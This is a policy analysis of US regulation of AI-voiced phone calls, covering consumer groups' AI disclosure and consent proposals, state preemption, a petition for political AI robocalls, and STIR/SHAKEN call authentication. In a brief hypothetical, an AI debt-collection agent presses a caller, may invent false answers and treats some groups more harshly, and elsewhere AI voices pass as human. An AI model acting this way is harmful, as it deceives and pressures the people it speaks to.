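Consumer groups asked for a narrower rule than the FCC had proposed. Saunders and Carter (2024), in *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers*, give the position of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), joined by EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Public Knowledge. They see no need for extra consent or disclosure when an AI voice only reads out an appointment time or a login code, because a human has settled the words and it makes no difference to the listener whether the voice is recorded or synthesised. Many other commenters had made the same point to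 the FCC about simple informational calls.

They want both protections for interactive calls, in which the AI asks questions and responds to answers, because the recipient may believe the caller is human. They want the same protections for calls that clone a particular person's voice or falsely claim to come from a particular business or government body, because even a one-way message of this kind can deceive the recipient about who is calling.

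The boundary needs some work, because Saunders and Carter at one point describe interactive calls as including those that give people "targeted specific information", which would seem to cover the appointment reminders they want to leave alone. Their other test, whether a human fixed the words in advance, is clearer. Under that test, a reminder that offers "press 1 to confirm" would face no new requirements, but the clinic's agent that negotiates a new appointment would require explicit consent and a disclosure because the model composes its replies during the call.

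In their main example, an AI debt collector asks a person questions to find out how much she can pay, then presses her to pay or promise to. She may think she is talking to a human who could take pity on her or who would know the rules. The model may invent a false answer, and if its training data are biased, it may press some groups harder than others. Disclosing that the caller is an AI would not correct the bias or the false answer, but it would give her a reason to check what she had heard or ask for a human. The example is hypothetical, and Saunders and Carter do not report a real case like it.

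The evidence they offer on fraud is more concrete but supports their proposal less well. In one case, a man demanded $50,000 from a mother in Georgia, using a clone of her daughter's voice to make it sound as if the daughter had been kidnapped. People reported losing more than $2.7 billion to impersonation scams in 2023, though that figure isn't limited to AI or phone calls. A scammer who ignores the consent rule will ignore a disclosure rule too. If honest callers disclose that they use AI, some people might even assume that any caller who doesn't is human. The case for disclosure is stronger for real businesses that have something to lose by disobeying, such as lenders and clinics.

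### The legal argument for explicit consent

Saunders and Carter argue that consent to artificial or prerecorded voice calls does not cover AI that converses. They rely on the FCC's view that consent depends on context, so a customer who gives a phone company her number for service calls has not agreed to sales calls. A 2015 FCC ruling similarly required calls to relate closely to the purpose for which the person gave the number.

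Those rulings concern what a call is about, and extending them to the technology used, as the NCLC's argument would, is a substantial step. Congress put artificial and prerecorded voices in a single phrase. If an AI voice counts as artificial when the law requires consent, a company can reasonably say that consent to artificial-voice calls covers AI voices too. The FCC could still adopt the extra requirement as a regulation, since Congress told it to make rules implementing section 227(b). But trial judges no longer have to accept the agency's interpretations, and a judge might ask where the Act distinguishes one artificial voice from another.

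A rule requiring callers to disclose AI during the call seems easier to defend legally, because it would extend the opening identification that section 227(d) already requires. A challenger could argue that Congress listed the required statements and did not include AI disclosure. The FCC would answer that the list is a minimum.

Saunders and Carter also propose to link the two protections by having the FCC treat a person's consent to AI calls as consent only to calls that contain the disclosure. This could greatly affect lawsuits, because section 227(b) includes a right to sue and section 227(d) does not. Suppose a lender has valid consent from 1,000 customers, and its agent calls each of them once without mentioning AI. Without the link, those customers would have trouble suing over the omission, but under the proposal the lender would have made 1,000 calls without consent and would owe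 at least $500,000.

The groups also argue for disclosure because people can withdraw consent at any time but cannot use that right sensibly without knowing what kind of call they are getting. Anyone can say "stop calling me" to a human or a machine, so this matters mostly to people who would accept calls from a company's staff but refuse them from its software. The groups separately asked for an automated opt-out on every machine-voiced call, including debt collection calls and appointment reminders. They reported that some medical offices tell patients that an outside contractor handles the reminders and that there is no way to pass on a request to stop.

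### People who speak through a machine

Some people with speech disabilities type what they want to say and have a device read it aloud. Others talk into software that recognises unusual speech and repeats it in a clearer synthetic voice. Under the FCC's 2024 ruling, no person is speaking on such a call, so a man who uses either tool to ring a friend's mobile may need her prior consent, and in theory she could claim $500 from him if he didn't have it.

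The FCC proposed to exempt these calls from the consent and identification rules if they contain no advertising or telemarketing. The exemption would cover any assistive technology, whether or not it uses AI, and callers would not have to prove they have a disability. Voiceitt, which makes such speech software, had asked for protection, and Microsoft had warned against accidentally restricting accessibility tools.

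Almost nobody objects to the aim, but the Act makes it hard to achieve. Exempt calls to mobile phones must not be charged to the recipient or use up their plan's minutes, and a caller cannot know what plan a friend has. Under the TRACED Act, a 2019 law against robocalls, each exemption must also limit the number of calls. The FCC did not want to limit how many calls a disabled person could make, so it tentatively concluded that the ban on advertising would serve as the limit. This reasoning is weak, because the ban restricts only what the calls contain.

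The NCLC and its allies preferred to exclude assistive devices from the meaning of "artificial voice", an alternative the FCC had also sought comment on. The exclusion would avoid both conditions, but the FCC would have to reconcile it with the Soundboard Ruling, since a person also controls a soundboard call. One possible distinction is that the disabled caller composes the words and is present for one conversation at a time, while a soundboard agent plays a company's script and may handle several calls at once.

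### What the commissioners objected to

Nathan Simington was the only commissioner who did not approve the whole document. He withheld full approval only from the part where the FCC asked about software that listens to calls in real time and warns people about scams or undisclosed AI voices. He did not object to disclosure, but he called the idea of endorsing "ubiquitous third-party monitoring of telephone calls" beyond the pale. The consumer groups opposed AI listening across the phone network just as strongly.

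Their shared objection makes a disclosure rule harder to enforce. If nobody monitors calls, the rule depends on recipients to report callers who don't disclose their use of AI, but a recipient who takes the AI for a human won't know there is a violation to report. Records from the caller or its software vendor could prove the violation, but they usually become available only after an investigation or lawsuit has begun.

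Brendan Carr, who now chairs the FCC, voted for the proposal after his colleagues made changes he had requested. He also cautioned that regulators should not act on speculative harms, should not write rules for AI when a problem also exists without it, and should protect American innovation. He said these concerns were mostly separate from the proposal, but his caution about AI-specific rules fits the NCLC's distinction quite well. A recorded reminder and a synthesised one raise the same problems, so there is little reason to regulate only the second, but recordings hardly ever posed the problem of a machine passing for a human in conversation.

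### Where the proposal stands

The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, lists the proposal (docket 23-362) under "Long-Term Actions", with the next action "Undetermined". The last event recorded is the end of the comment period in October 2024.

The label alone does not show that the FCC has abandoned the idea, because all 15 entries from its consumer bureau carry it. They include the FCC's main TCPA proceeding, in which a change to the rules for banks took effect in November. The two years without a recorded step are stronger evidence. The FCC has also recently been interested in loosening the rules. In October 2026 it was considering a conservative group's request to relax them for political robocalls, including ones with AI voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).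 The present FCC seems unlikely to adopt a disclosure rule soon.

### State laws and the fight over preemption

States have acted ahead of the FCC. Saunders and Carter note that a 2024 Utah law requires businesses in certain transactions to tell people they are dealing with generative AI, and to say so aloud at the start of a spoken exchange. That duty appears to apply regardless of who placed the call, whereas the FCC's proposal would cover only outbound calls. The European Union's AI Act also includes a disclosure duty.

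Federal agencies' power to override such state laws has been in dispute since September 2025, when the FCC asked whether state limits on AI were effectively preventing companies from providing wireline phone service. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the agency set aside state laws that have this effect. INCOMPAS, a trade association, wanted the inquiry to also cover restrictions on spam detection and automated customer service.

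In *Reply Comments of the States of Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware* (2025), the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia replied that the FCC has no power to override state AI laws. They argued that Congress defined telecommunications as carrying information without changing it, while AI generates and transforms information, which makes it an "information service" that the FCC cannot regulate. A federal appeals court held in *Mozilla v. FCC* that where the agency cannot regulate, it cannot override state law either. The attorneys general added that section 253 requires an actual or effective barrier to phone service, and the FCC had identified none. Their argument is persuasive for AI laws in general. A law that requires a caller to say "I am an AI", for example, does not stop any phone company from connecting the call.

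President Trump widened the dispute on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order directs the FCC to consider a federal standard for AI model reporting and disclosure that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC must open that proceeding within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes a review of state AI laws, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. Commerce must identify, among others, state laws that violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. Carr said that the FCC would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported.

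The Commerce review was due on 11 March 2026. It had still not appeared in late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), so the FCC's 90 days had not begun. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, reviews the year's federal moves. It covers the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed FTC policy statement, but mentions no FCC proceeding. The FCC has probably not opened one, though the omission does not prove it.

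A federal standard for AI models may not affect state laws about phone calls. The standard would apply to a developer such as OpenAI, while a law like Utah's applies to the business that uses the model to talk to someone. The TCPA gives the FCC a more direct way to override state call-disclosure rules. Section 227(f) preserves stricter state laws on artificial voices for in-state calls, but it makes an exception for standards the FCC sets under section 227(d). An in-call disclosure rule based on section 227(d) could therefore displace state rules that require different wording. A federal consent rule made under section 227(b) would leave stricter state rules for in-state calls in place. Consumer groups that want a federal disclosure rule therefore have reason to ask for one that expressly lets states go further.

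The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill keeps state rules for those who deploy or use AI, so a state could probably still require a clinic or lender to disclose that its caller is AI. A state's authority is less certain over a company that both builds a voice agent and runs the calls, because a court might treat it as a developer. In November, Trahan called for the bill to set only a minimum, which would let states keep more protective laws.

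## The view that the consent rule is too strict

Club for Growth, a conservative group that backs lower taxes and smaller government, petitioned the FCC on 31 August 2026 to let callers make noncommercial political calls to mobile phones in an artificial or prerecorded voice, including an AI-generated one, without the recipient's prior consent. The group hoped to reach voters this way before the midterm elections on 3 November, but the change would apply to political callers of every party. Consumer groups, by contrast, want many AI callers to ask for more consent than other robocallers do.

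### What Club for Growth proposed

Political callers can already ring landlines without consent, and Club for Growth proposed letting them ring mobiles on the same conditions. According to the Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), a caller could ring the same number no more than three times in any 30 days, and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list. Club for Growth also accepted the usual condition that exempt calls to mobiles cost the recipient nothing, though a campaign working from a voter list may find this hard to guarantee.

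The group called its filing a request for a waiver, but the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) notes that the group was also seeking an exemption from the Act. It needs the exemption because an agency can waive its own rules but not a statute.

Club for Growth argues that its calls are not "robocalls" because a human initiates the dial and an AI agent then conducts an interview, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*. If that took the calls outside section 227(b), the group would not need an exemption. Having a human dial may settle whether the caller used an autodialer, but the Act restricts artificial voices separately, and the voter still hears one. *Howard* does not help the group either, because the AI's voice begins the conversation. Having a human start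 each call also does little to slow the calling, since a worker who starts one every five seconds can start 720 in an hour.

At the same time, the FCC sought comment on a petition from Joe Shields, who wants it to classify some texting systems as autodialers. In those systems, a "perfunctory human being" only clicks "send", thousands of times an hour. Shepardson's report mistakenly applies that description to Club for Growth's system. The mistake is understandable because both petitions concern how much weight to give a person's token involvement.

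### Languages, polls and equal treatment

On practical grounds, the group argues that AI callers could speak to voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, the Associated Press reports. A campaign with no Vietnamese-speaking volunteers could use an AI voice agent to call Vietnamese-speaking voters. The consent rule is awkward for such a campaign, which has nobody who could call those voters and ask for their consent in Vietnamese.

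The polling argument has merit. If pollsters may use AI interviewers only to call people who have agreed to automated calls, those people may differ from other voters, and interviewing more of them does not remove the bias. Human interviewers can call people who have not consented, but they cost more. However, the exemption would cover persuasion as well as polling. If dozens of political groups used it, more people might stop answering unknown numbers, and pollsters would lose what they had gained. An exemption for surveys alone would avoid some of this, though campaigns could disguise persuasion calls as surveys.

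Club for Growth also wants mobiles treated like landlines. Most American adults no longer have a landline, so being able to call landlines without consent helps campaigns less than it used to, especially in reaching young voters. In an earlier petition, the Credit Union National Association asked the FCC to end what it called "antiquated distinctions" between informational calls to the two kinds of phone, according to JD Supra's *TCPA FCC Petitions Tracker*. But people carry their mobiles to work and to bed, so an unwanted call can interrupt more of their lives. Equal treatment could also mean requiring consent for calls to landlines.

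The comparison that the group's president, David McIntosh, makes most often is with the calls that the FCC already exempts on mobiles. In McIntosh's view, which the Associated Press also reports, talking to a voter deserves no less constitutional protection than telling someone that a parcel is on its way. The proposed conditions, however, mostly come from the landline rules, which are looser:

| | Political calls to landlines now | Exempt delivery, bank and medical calls to mobiles | Proposed political calls to mobiles |
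|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the call | Any household | People with a parcel, account or appointment | Any voter |
| Length | No limit | Generally a minute or less | No limit listed |
| Free to the recipient | Not required | Required | Required |

According to JD Supra, the exempt bank calls concern suspected fraud, data breaches, steps to prevent identity theft, and money transfers. In each case something has happened that affects the recipient, who would probably want to know. A short call telling voters that their polling place has moved would be comparable, but a ten-minute AI interview about tax policy would not, however important the subject.

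### What the Supreme Court decided in *Barr*

Club for Growth says the consent rule chills important political speech. The First Amendment strongly protects such speech, but it does not guarantee speakers every means of delivering it. If a court finds that a restriction depends on the subject or message, the government must usually show that the restriction is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test, known as strict scrutiny. A restriction that applies regardless of subject or message faces an easier test. It must serve a significant interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, and it must leave speakers other good ways to reach people.

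The Supreme Court applied these principles to the TCPA in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). Congress had amended the Act in 2015 to allow robocalls to mobile phones without consent if they were made to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. The consultants' association and several other groups, which wanted to make political robocalls to mobiles, argued that Congress had made the whole restriction depend on content by favouring one subject. They asked the Court to strike down the entire restriction.

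Six justices agreed that the debt exemption violated the First Amendment. But seven decided to remedy this by removing the exemption and keeping the restriction. Political callers still needed consent, and collectors of government debt now needed it too. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that this gave the winning side nothing and took a right away from debt collectors who were not parties to the case.

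*Barr* helps Club for Growth because it shows that the government cannot lightly favor one subject over another, as the FCC's exemptions for parcels, banks and medical appointments seem to do. But if a political group challenged those exemptions and won, the judge would probably follow *Barr* and strike them down. Political groups would still need consent for their calls, and banks would then need it for their automated fraud alerts to mobiles.

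The exemption that Club for Growth wants could fail in the same way. A blood bank that wanted to ring mobiles for donors might complain that the FCC was favouring politics over health. EPIC, which asked the FCC in October 2026 to deny the petition entirely, also argues that "political call" has no workable definition. A call about a tariff could come from a candidate, a charity or a steel company. The FCC could reduce both problems by exempting all noncommercial calls, much as it does on landlines. This would be legally safer because courts give the government more room to regulate advertising separately, but it would also produce more calls, since the exemption would cover charities, churches and pollsters as well as campaigns.

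Attacking the consent rule directly looks less promising. The leading opinion in *Barr* rejected the argument that one narrow exemption showed that Congress no longer cared about privacy. In a brief in the case, NCLC argued that protecting people from unsolicited automated calls to mobiles was a compelling interest, which would satisfy the first part of even the strict test. If no exemption favoured a particular subject, the easier test would probably apply. Campaigns could also still reach voters by having humans ring mobiles, sending texts without an autodialer, using the post, or ringing landlines. These methods cost more or reach fewer people than an AI voice agent, but the First Amendment does not entitle speakers to the cheapest method.

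### The case for businesses

Businesses could make a broader argument that has little to do with politics. Suppose a manufacturer wants to tell 5,000 past buyers that it will replace a faulty part for free. It has their mobile numbers from the shops that sold the product, but nobody asked the buyers to agree to automated calls. Human staff could ring them all in about 417 hours, at 12 calls an hour. An AI voice agent could do it in an afternoon, but without consent the manufacturer would risk at least $2.5 million in damages.

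Unlike the one-way machines that Congress called a nuisance in 1991, the manufacturer's agent can answer a question about the part, book a fitting, call back on Thursday or stop when the buyer says no. A buyer may well prefer such an agent to a recording or a tired employee reading from a script. The difference is a weak argument about what the current statute means, especially for calls to mobiles, but a reasonable argument for changing it.

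Even with a responsive agent, scale is still a problem. A business that pays someone to make each call has a reason to leave out people who are unlikely to be interested. If the next call costs a few cents, that reason almost disappears, while the person who answers loses as much time as before. The consent rule makes the caller take account of that loss. A responsive agent could even be worse for some recipients, because an agent that can respond to every excuse is harder to get rid of than a recording.

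Callers also complain about the cost of lawsuits. The Institute for Free Speech (IFS, 2025), which opposes many restrictions on political speech, argued to the FCC in April 2025 that damages of up to $1,500 a call encourage nuisance suits, even over calls to stored lists of numbers, which the Supreme Court has held are not autodialed. It added that people in politics have a further motive to sue, to punish their opponents. Orrick's *Petition urges FCC to clarify Telephone Consumer Protection Act, curb litigation abuse* (2025) reports that businesses made a similar complaint about "frivolous" suits over the hours at which they sent marketing texts.

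Neither complaint was about AI voices, but the same concern applies to them because a caller who misreads its own consent records can owe damages on thousands of calls. This concern supports lower damages or a defense for honest mistakes more directly than it supports dropping the consent requirement. With either change, a campaign could correct an error without being financially ruined, and the rule would still prohibit AI calls to voters who had never agreed to them.

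Critics also complain that the rules burden the wrong people. The American Association of Political Consultants (2024) opposed the FCC's AI disclosure proposal partly because it believed the proposal would burden campaigns without dealing with callers who deceive people. Commsrisk, a trade publication, argues that American law has failed for years to punish the misuse of much simpler robocall technology. Fraudsters do ignore consent rules, but Congress also wanted to stop unwanted calls from honest callers, who are the most likely to obey. If the FCC dropped the consent rule, lawful callers would make many more calls, while fraudsters would carry on much as before.

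### Why opponents think the limits would fail

The limit of three calls in 30 days applies to each caller separately. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) gives NCLC's objection that the limit would be meaningless because so many campaigns, political action committees and nonprofits could call. If 20 groups were calling voters in a swing district, a voter there could receive 60 calls in 30 days without any group exceeding the limit.

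NCLC also objects that callers could take ten days to act on a request to stop, which may be too late near an election. The delay matters less than the number of callers, because a group that has already used one of its three calls can make only two more in that time. The FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules* explains that the national do-not-call registry does not cover campaign calls, so the voter would have to make the same request to all 20 groups. One shared list for refusing political AI calls would protect her better than 20 separate ones, but Club for Growth did not include it in its proposed conditions.

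Opponents also expect more deception. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that campaigns could imitate an opponent's voice to spread "a blatant lie", according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice was more concerned about live conversations, in which an AI might make false promises about a candidate. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology said voters may not know what the AI does with the information they give it.

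Some federal and state laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply. By late October, 31 states had election-deepfake laws in force, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). Only Louisiana's expressly covers phone calls, and it requires an AI call in a public figure's voice to disclose this at the start. The FCC could also exempt AI voices other than clones of real people, which would answer much of Schumer's objection without affecting an ordinary poll in a generic voice.

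Harper's stronger point is that the exemption would weaken a deterrent. In 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest or debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the TCPA for calling mobile phones without consent, and did not have to prove that the message was false. Under the proposed exemption, the FCC would have had to show that they broke one of its conditions, such as offering an opt-out. A careful caller could meet those conditions and still deceive people, and prosecutors would then have to rely on laws about the message itself, which are usually harder to enforce.

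Club for Growth mostly replies that political speech should be treated at least as well as routine notices, and that it is not trying to promote robocalls. Its intentions matter little, because anyone could use the exemption. The group planned to spend $175 million on the midterms, so it could presumably afford human callers. A town council candidate might not be able to, and so has a better claim to be harmed by the rule.

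### No action before the election

Gomez also objected to the timing, saying that the FCC should not change the rules "at the 11th hour". Two years earlier, Brendan Carr, now the FCC's chair, had opposed new rules on AI in political advertisements because they would arrive "at the eleventh hour" before an election (Carr, 2024, *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*). Although Carr opposed adding restrictions and Gomez opposed removing one, either change would have made campaigns finish under different rules from the ones they had planned under.

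As the comment period closed on 19 October, an FCC spokesperson said the agency had "zero plans" to act on the petition, and the agency described asking for comments as routine. Token Runner found no order on the docket on 28 October. As of early December 2026, the FCC does not appear to have issued one since the election either. Political groups still need consent to call mobile phones with AI voices.

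## The view that phone companies should do the policing

Fraudsters ignore consent rules, but they still need a phone company to put their calls onto the network, and that company can find out who they are and refuse. Supporters of this view want the law to focus on phone companies, requiring each one to check its customers and disconnecting any company that doesn't.

There are far fewer phone companies than callers. The United States had 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024, but only 10,872 providers had filings in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database in April 2026, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules on dealings between phone companies. A small number of companies may carry most of the illegal calls. ZipDX, a conference-call company, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed,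 and 45 carriers for 90%.

This approach also avoids the dispute over whether a conversational AI uses an "artificial voice". A provider can notice that a new customer is placing 50,000 calls a day without knowing what kind of voice is on them.

### How a phone company signs a call

Suppose the clinic's AI voice agent rings a patient. Under the call authentication system, STIR/SHAKEN, the call should reach her like this:

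1. The originating provider creates a small data packet containing its own name, the calling number and a letter grade, known as an attestation.
2. It signs the packet with a digital certificate and attaches it to the request that sets up the call, along with the location of a public key for checking the signature.
3. Intermediate providers pass the packet along with the call.
4. The patient's phone company uses the key to check the signature. It can then feed the result into software that helps decide whether to block the call, label it as spam or let it ring normally.

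The grade shows how much the signing provider claims to know:

| Grade | Knows its customer? | Has verified the customer's link to the number? | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | The clinic calls from a number that this provider gave it |
| B | Yes | No | The clinic calls from a number that another provider gave it |
| C | No | No | The call comes from abroad through a US gateway |

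An A therefore means that, as far as the provider knows, nobody has spoofed the number. It does not show that the people called gave consent, because the provider does not check the clinic's consent forms before signing. The grade also does not depend on whether the voice is real. If an insurance broker has an AI voice agent call 20,000 strangers from the broker's own number, every call can properly carry an A.

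Displaying a false number isn't always illegal. A business may display its main number when it calls from another line. Federal law prohibits spoofing only when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

The grades also depend on how carefully providers check. The technical standard leaves each provider to decide what establishes a customer's right to a number. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 of the fake Biden robocalls after relying on its customer's own assurance about the numbers, but the number on the caller ID belonged to someone else. Lingo later settled with the FCC.

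AI callers can make these checks harder because many companies may stand between the business and the phone network. If the clinic rents its agent from a vendor, and the vendor rents phone lines from a calling platform, the originating provider may know only the platform. The FCC describes the same "knowledge gap" for resold phone service, where the provider that signs a call often cannot identify the person or business making it.

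A provider also needs permission to sign calls from the STIR/SHAKEN Governance Authority, an industry body. The authority requires it to file a revenue form with the FCC, obtain a company code and appear in the Robocall Mitigation Database, but does not require a check that it is a legitimate business. The authority told FCC staff that the only companies whose signing rights it had permanently withdrawn on its own initiative were those that failed to pay their fees or supply revenue data. It has also withdrawn rights after FCC enforcement, and some companies have corrected bad signing after complaints.

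### Tracing a call and cutting off its source

Investigators can follow a suspicious call backwards, a process called traceback. The Industry Traceback Group, a private body under FCC oversight, asks the recipient's phone company which provider handed it the call. It then asks that provider the same question, and so on until it reaches the provider whose customer placed the call. A signature can shorten the search because it identifies the company that signed the call, but the search can stall if a provider does not reply.

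The FCC can act on what it learns by removing a phone company from the Robocall Mitigation Database. Other providers may not accept calls directly from a company that is not in the database. Phone companies have had to file there since 2021, and each must now describe how it prevents illegal robocalls and state whether it signs its calls. The database held more than 11,000 filings in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

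Removing a company can therefore put it out of business, and the FCC has used this power on a large scale. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 providers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay. It removed nearly 1,400 companies in the summer of 2025, according to *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026). That figure is a poor measure of how many illegal calls the FCC stopped, because a company's paperwork doesn't reliably show whether it is harmless or crooked. The FCC is also looking into whether some people keep dummy filings ready for when they need a new company.

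The FCC can use a slower process when a provider is carrying suspicious calls. It sends the provider a notice, then an initial order if the response is inadequate, and then a final order, which requires the companies that take calls directly from the provider to stop doing so 30 days later. In April 2024 the FCC notified Veriwave Telco about robocalls offering tax relief, and Veriwave did not respond. The FCC told Congress that it issued the initial order on 8 July. That order only warned of a final order. A robocaller can place an enormous number of calls in three months, or move to another provider.

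Other phone companies could act sooner, but they don't always. NCLC told the FCC that repeated tracebacks had identified a provider called SK Teleco as a source of scam calls, yet downstream companies kept accepting its traffic. The Industry Traceback Group has found clusters of providers that appear to be the same operation under different names. Cutting off the 25 carriers in ZipDX's analysis might remove much less than 80% of illegal calls, because their owners could return with new companies.

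### Has signing reduced spoofing?

Congress's deadline for signing calls on internet-based networks was 30 June 2021, though some providers received extensions. The FCC's complaint counts since then offer some encouragement:

| Complaints about | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive caller ID | 57,075 | 31,594 | 29,180 | -49% |
| Robocalls and junk faxes | 46,189 | 31,042 | 33,137 | -28% |
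| Sales calls | 97,677 | 57,917 | 73,028 | -25% |

Complaints about deceptive caller ID fell the most, and they kept falling in 2024 while the other two kinds rose. This is roughly what would happen if signing made spoofing harder but did little to stop unwanted calls from genuine numbers. The evidence is weak because people can complain only about spoofing they notice, and the categories overlap.

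People reported losing $948 million to phone fraud in 2024, with a median loss of $1,500, according to Federal Trade Commission figures that the FCC cites. In a survey published in February 2026 by Hiya, which sells call-protection software, 15% of respondents said they had lost money to a phone scam in the previous year.

Several organisations have sent the FCC figures on how providers grade bad calls. They include Numeracle, TransUnion and Transaction Network Services, which sell caller-identity or call-analysis services, and the American Bankers Association, whose members' phone numbers scammers often spoof.

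| Organisation | Calls it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracle | Illegal calls | 48% had an A |
| TransUnion | Calls from the ten most prolific sources of robocalls | 89.4% had an A |
| American Bankers Association | 12,900 calls that spoofed 47 large banks, retailers and health-care providers | More than half had an A or B |
| Transaction Network Services | Calls from invalid numbers, first half of 2025 | About 8% had an A at certain top-tier carriers, and 57% at other carriers |

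The first two figures don't show that anyone graded a call wrongly, because a scammer who calls from his own number can deserve an A. The bankers' figure is more troubling, since a spoofed call should never receive an A, but it also includes B grades, and a carrier that gives a B makes no claim about the number. The Transaction Network Services figure is the clearest evidence of bad grading. Nobody can have a right to an invalid number, so every A in that group was a mistake or a lie. The figure also suggests that smaller carriers grade calls much less carefully than the largest ones do.

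These organisations have a commercial interest in better caller identification, and each chose its own sample, but the FCC and the Governance Authority both accept that improper grading is a problem. An A grade is currently a poor guide to whether a caller is honest.

### What the FCC has proposed under Carr

Since October 2025 the FCC has put forward five sets of changes aimed at different stages of a call. Apart from the rules in the second column, all appear to still be proposals as of early December 2026.

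| Subject and date | Rules already adopted | Main changes under consideration | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller identity, October 2025 | Providers must sign calls on internet-based networks | A verified name alongside any sign of an A grade; labels on foreign calls | None in TLP's summary |
| Phone numbers, March 2026 | Internet phone companies with direct access to numbers must make robocall certifications | Similar duties for other number holders and resellers; only one level of resale | None in Carr's statement |
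| Customers, April 2026 | Originating providers must know their customers | Specific identity checks; fines for each call | A possible tool for checking customers |
| Other providers, May 2026 | Providers must take reasonable steps against high volumes of illegal calls from one another | Fixed checks; blocking of unsigned internet calls | The fake Biden calls; fake staff photos |
| The database, July 2026 | Providers must file, keep filings current and renew them every year | More detailed filings; quicker removal; barriers to returning | None in Carr's statement |

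**Caller identity.** Some phones already show a mark when a call has an A grade. According to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections*, a law firm's summary, phone companies would have to show a verified name whenever they show this mark. The patient would see the clinic's name before answering but would not learn that an AI was calling. US gateways would also have to mark calls from abroad so that the recipient's phone could display a warning.

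The FCC (2026) reports that most of its robocall investigations have involved resold phone numbers. In one, a car-warranty operation obtained more than a million numbers through resellers. According to an FCC (2026) news release, some providers help callers avoid detection by "cycling" through numbers, sometimes using each only once. Call signing alone won't stop this, because a caller who holds each number can still receive an A-level attestation.

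The FCC is therefore considering whether to limit numbers to one resale. In his statement on the proposal, Carr reasoned that robocalls are much harder to make without a supply of numbers. The proposal would build on an order that imposed robocall certifications on existing internet phone companies with direct access to numbers, according to Mintz's *FCC Proposes New Numbering Policies to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026). A resale limit could also affect honest AI callers. If a voice-agent vendor buys numbers from a platform that bought them from a carrier, and then supplies one to a clinic, that may count as a second resale.

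An originating provider must already take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep illegal callers off its network, but the FCC has never prescribed specific checks. Its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asks whether to require every new or renewing customer to give a name, physical address, government ID number and second phone number. Customers who place many calls would also have to state what the service is for and which internet addresses they will call from. Providers would check company records and look for warning signs, such as a virtual office, a brand-new website or payment in cryptocurrency.

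The proposed checks are modeled on those in banking, which are meant to prevent money laundering. Providers might have to keep the records for four years after a customer leaves, to match the FCC's time limit for acting against spoofing and intentional illegal robocalls. Most of the proposal is still a list of questions. The most definite part is a proposed base fine of $2,500 for each illegal call that results from a provider's failure to follow the rule. Carr said that some providers "do the bare minimum (or worse)", and that fines for each call would match the penalty to the harm.

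If a provider failed to check the insurance broker in the earlier example, the base fine for 20,000 illegal calls would be $50 million, five times the minimum damages the broker would owe the recipients. A provider facing such a fine would have good reason to turn away a customer it could not identify.

The proposal discusses AI only as a way to check customers. The FCC asks how well automated tools detect suspicious customers, and whether to protect providers that use effective tools from penalties. Its proposed questions for customers don't cover whether they will use AI voices or how they obtained consent. Adding both questions would take little effort, and investigators could compare the answers with the calls.

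In May the FCC proposed that each phone provider check any other provider that sends it calls. The receiving provider would have to collect and verify information about the sender, review its record with the FCC, monitor its traffic and refuse it service if the evidence pointed to illegal calls. The new duty would apply to any illegal calls, whereas the present one applies to "a high volume of illegal traffic". The checks would include looking for stock or AI-generated staff photos on the sender's website and talking to one of its owners or leaders, though a conversation is less reassuring now that software can hold one in a convincing human voice.

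The proposal would also set a base fine of $1,000 for each wrongly graded call and require providers to block unsigned internet calls at every stage (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The Governance Authority would have to vet companies before letting them sign calls. These measures address the weaknesses in the grading figures more directly than the identity or database proposals.

Rules that took effect in February 2026 require providers to renew their database filings each year and pay a fee. Providers must also report changes within ten business days, and the base fine for submitting false information is $10,000. The July proposal would go further, making it easier to remove providers from the database and harder for them to return.

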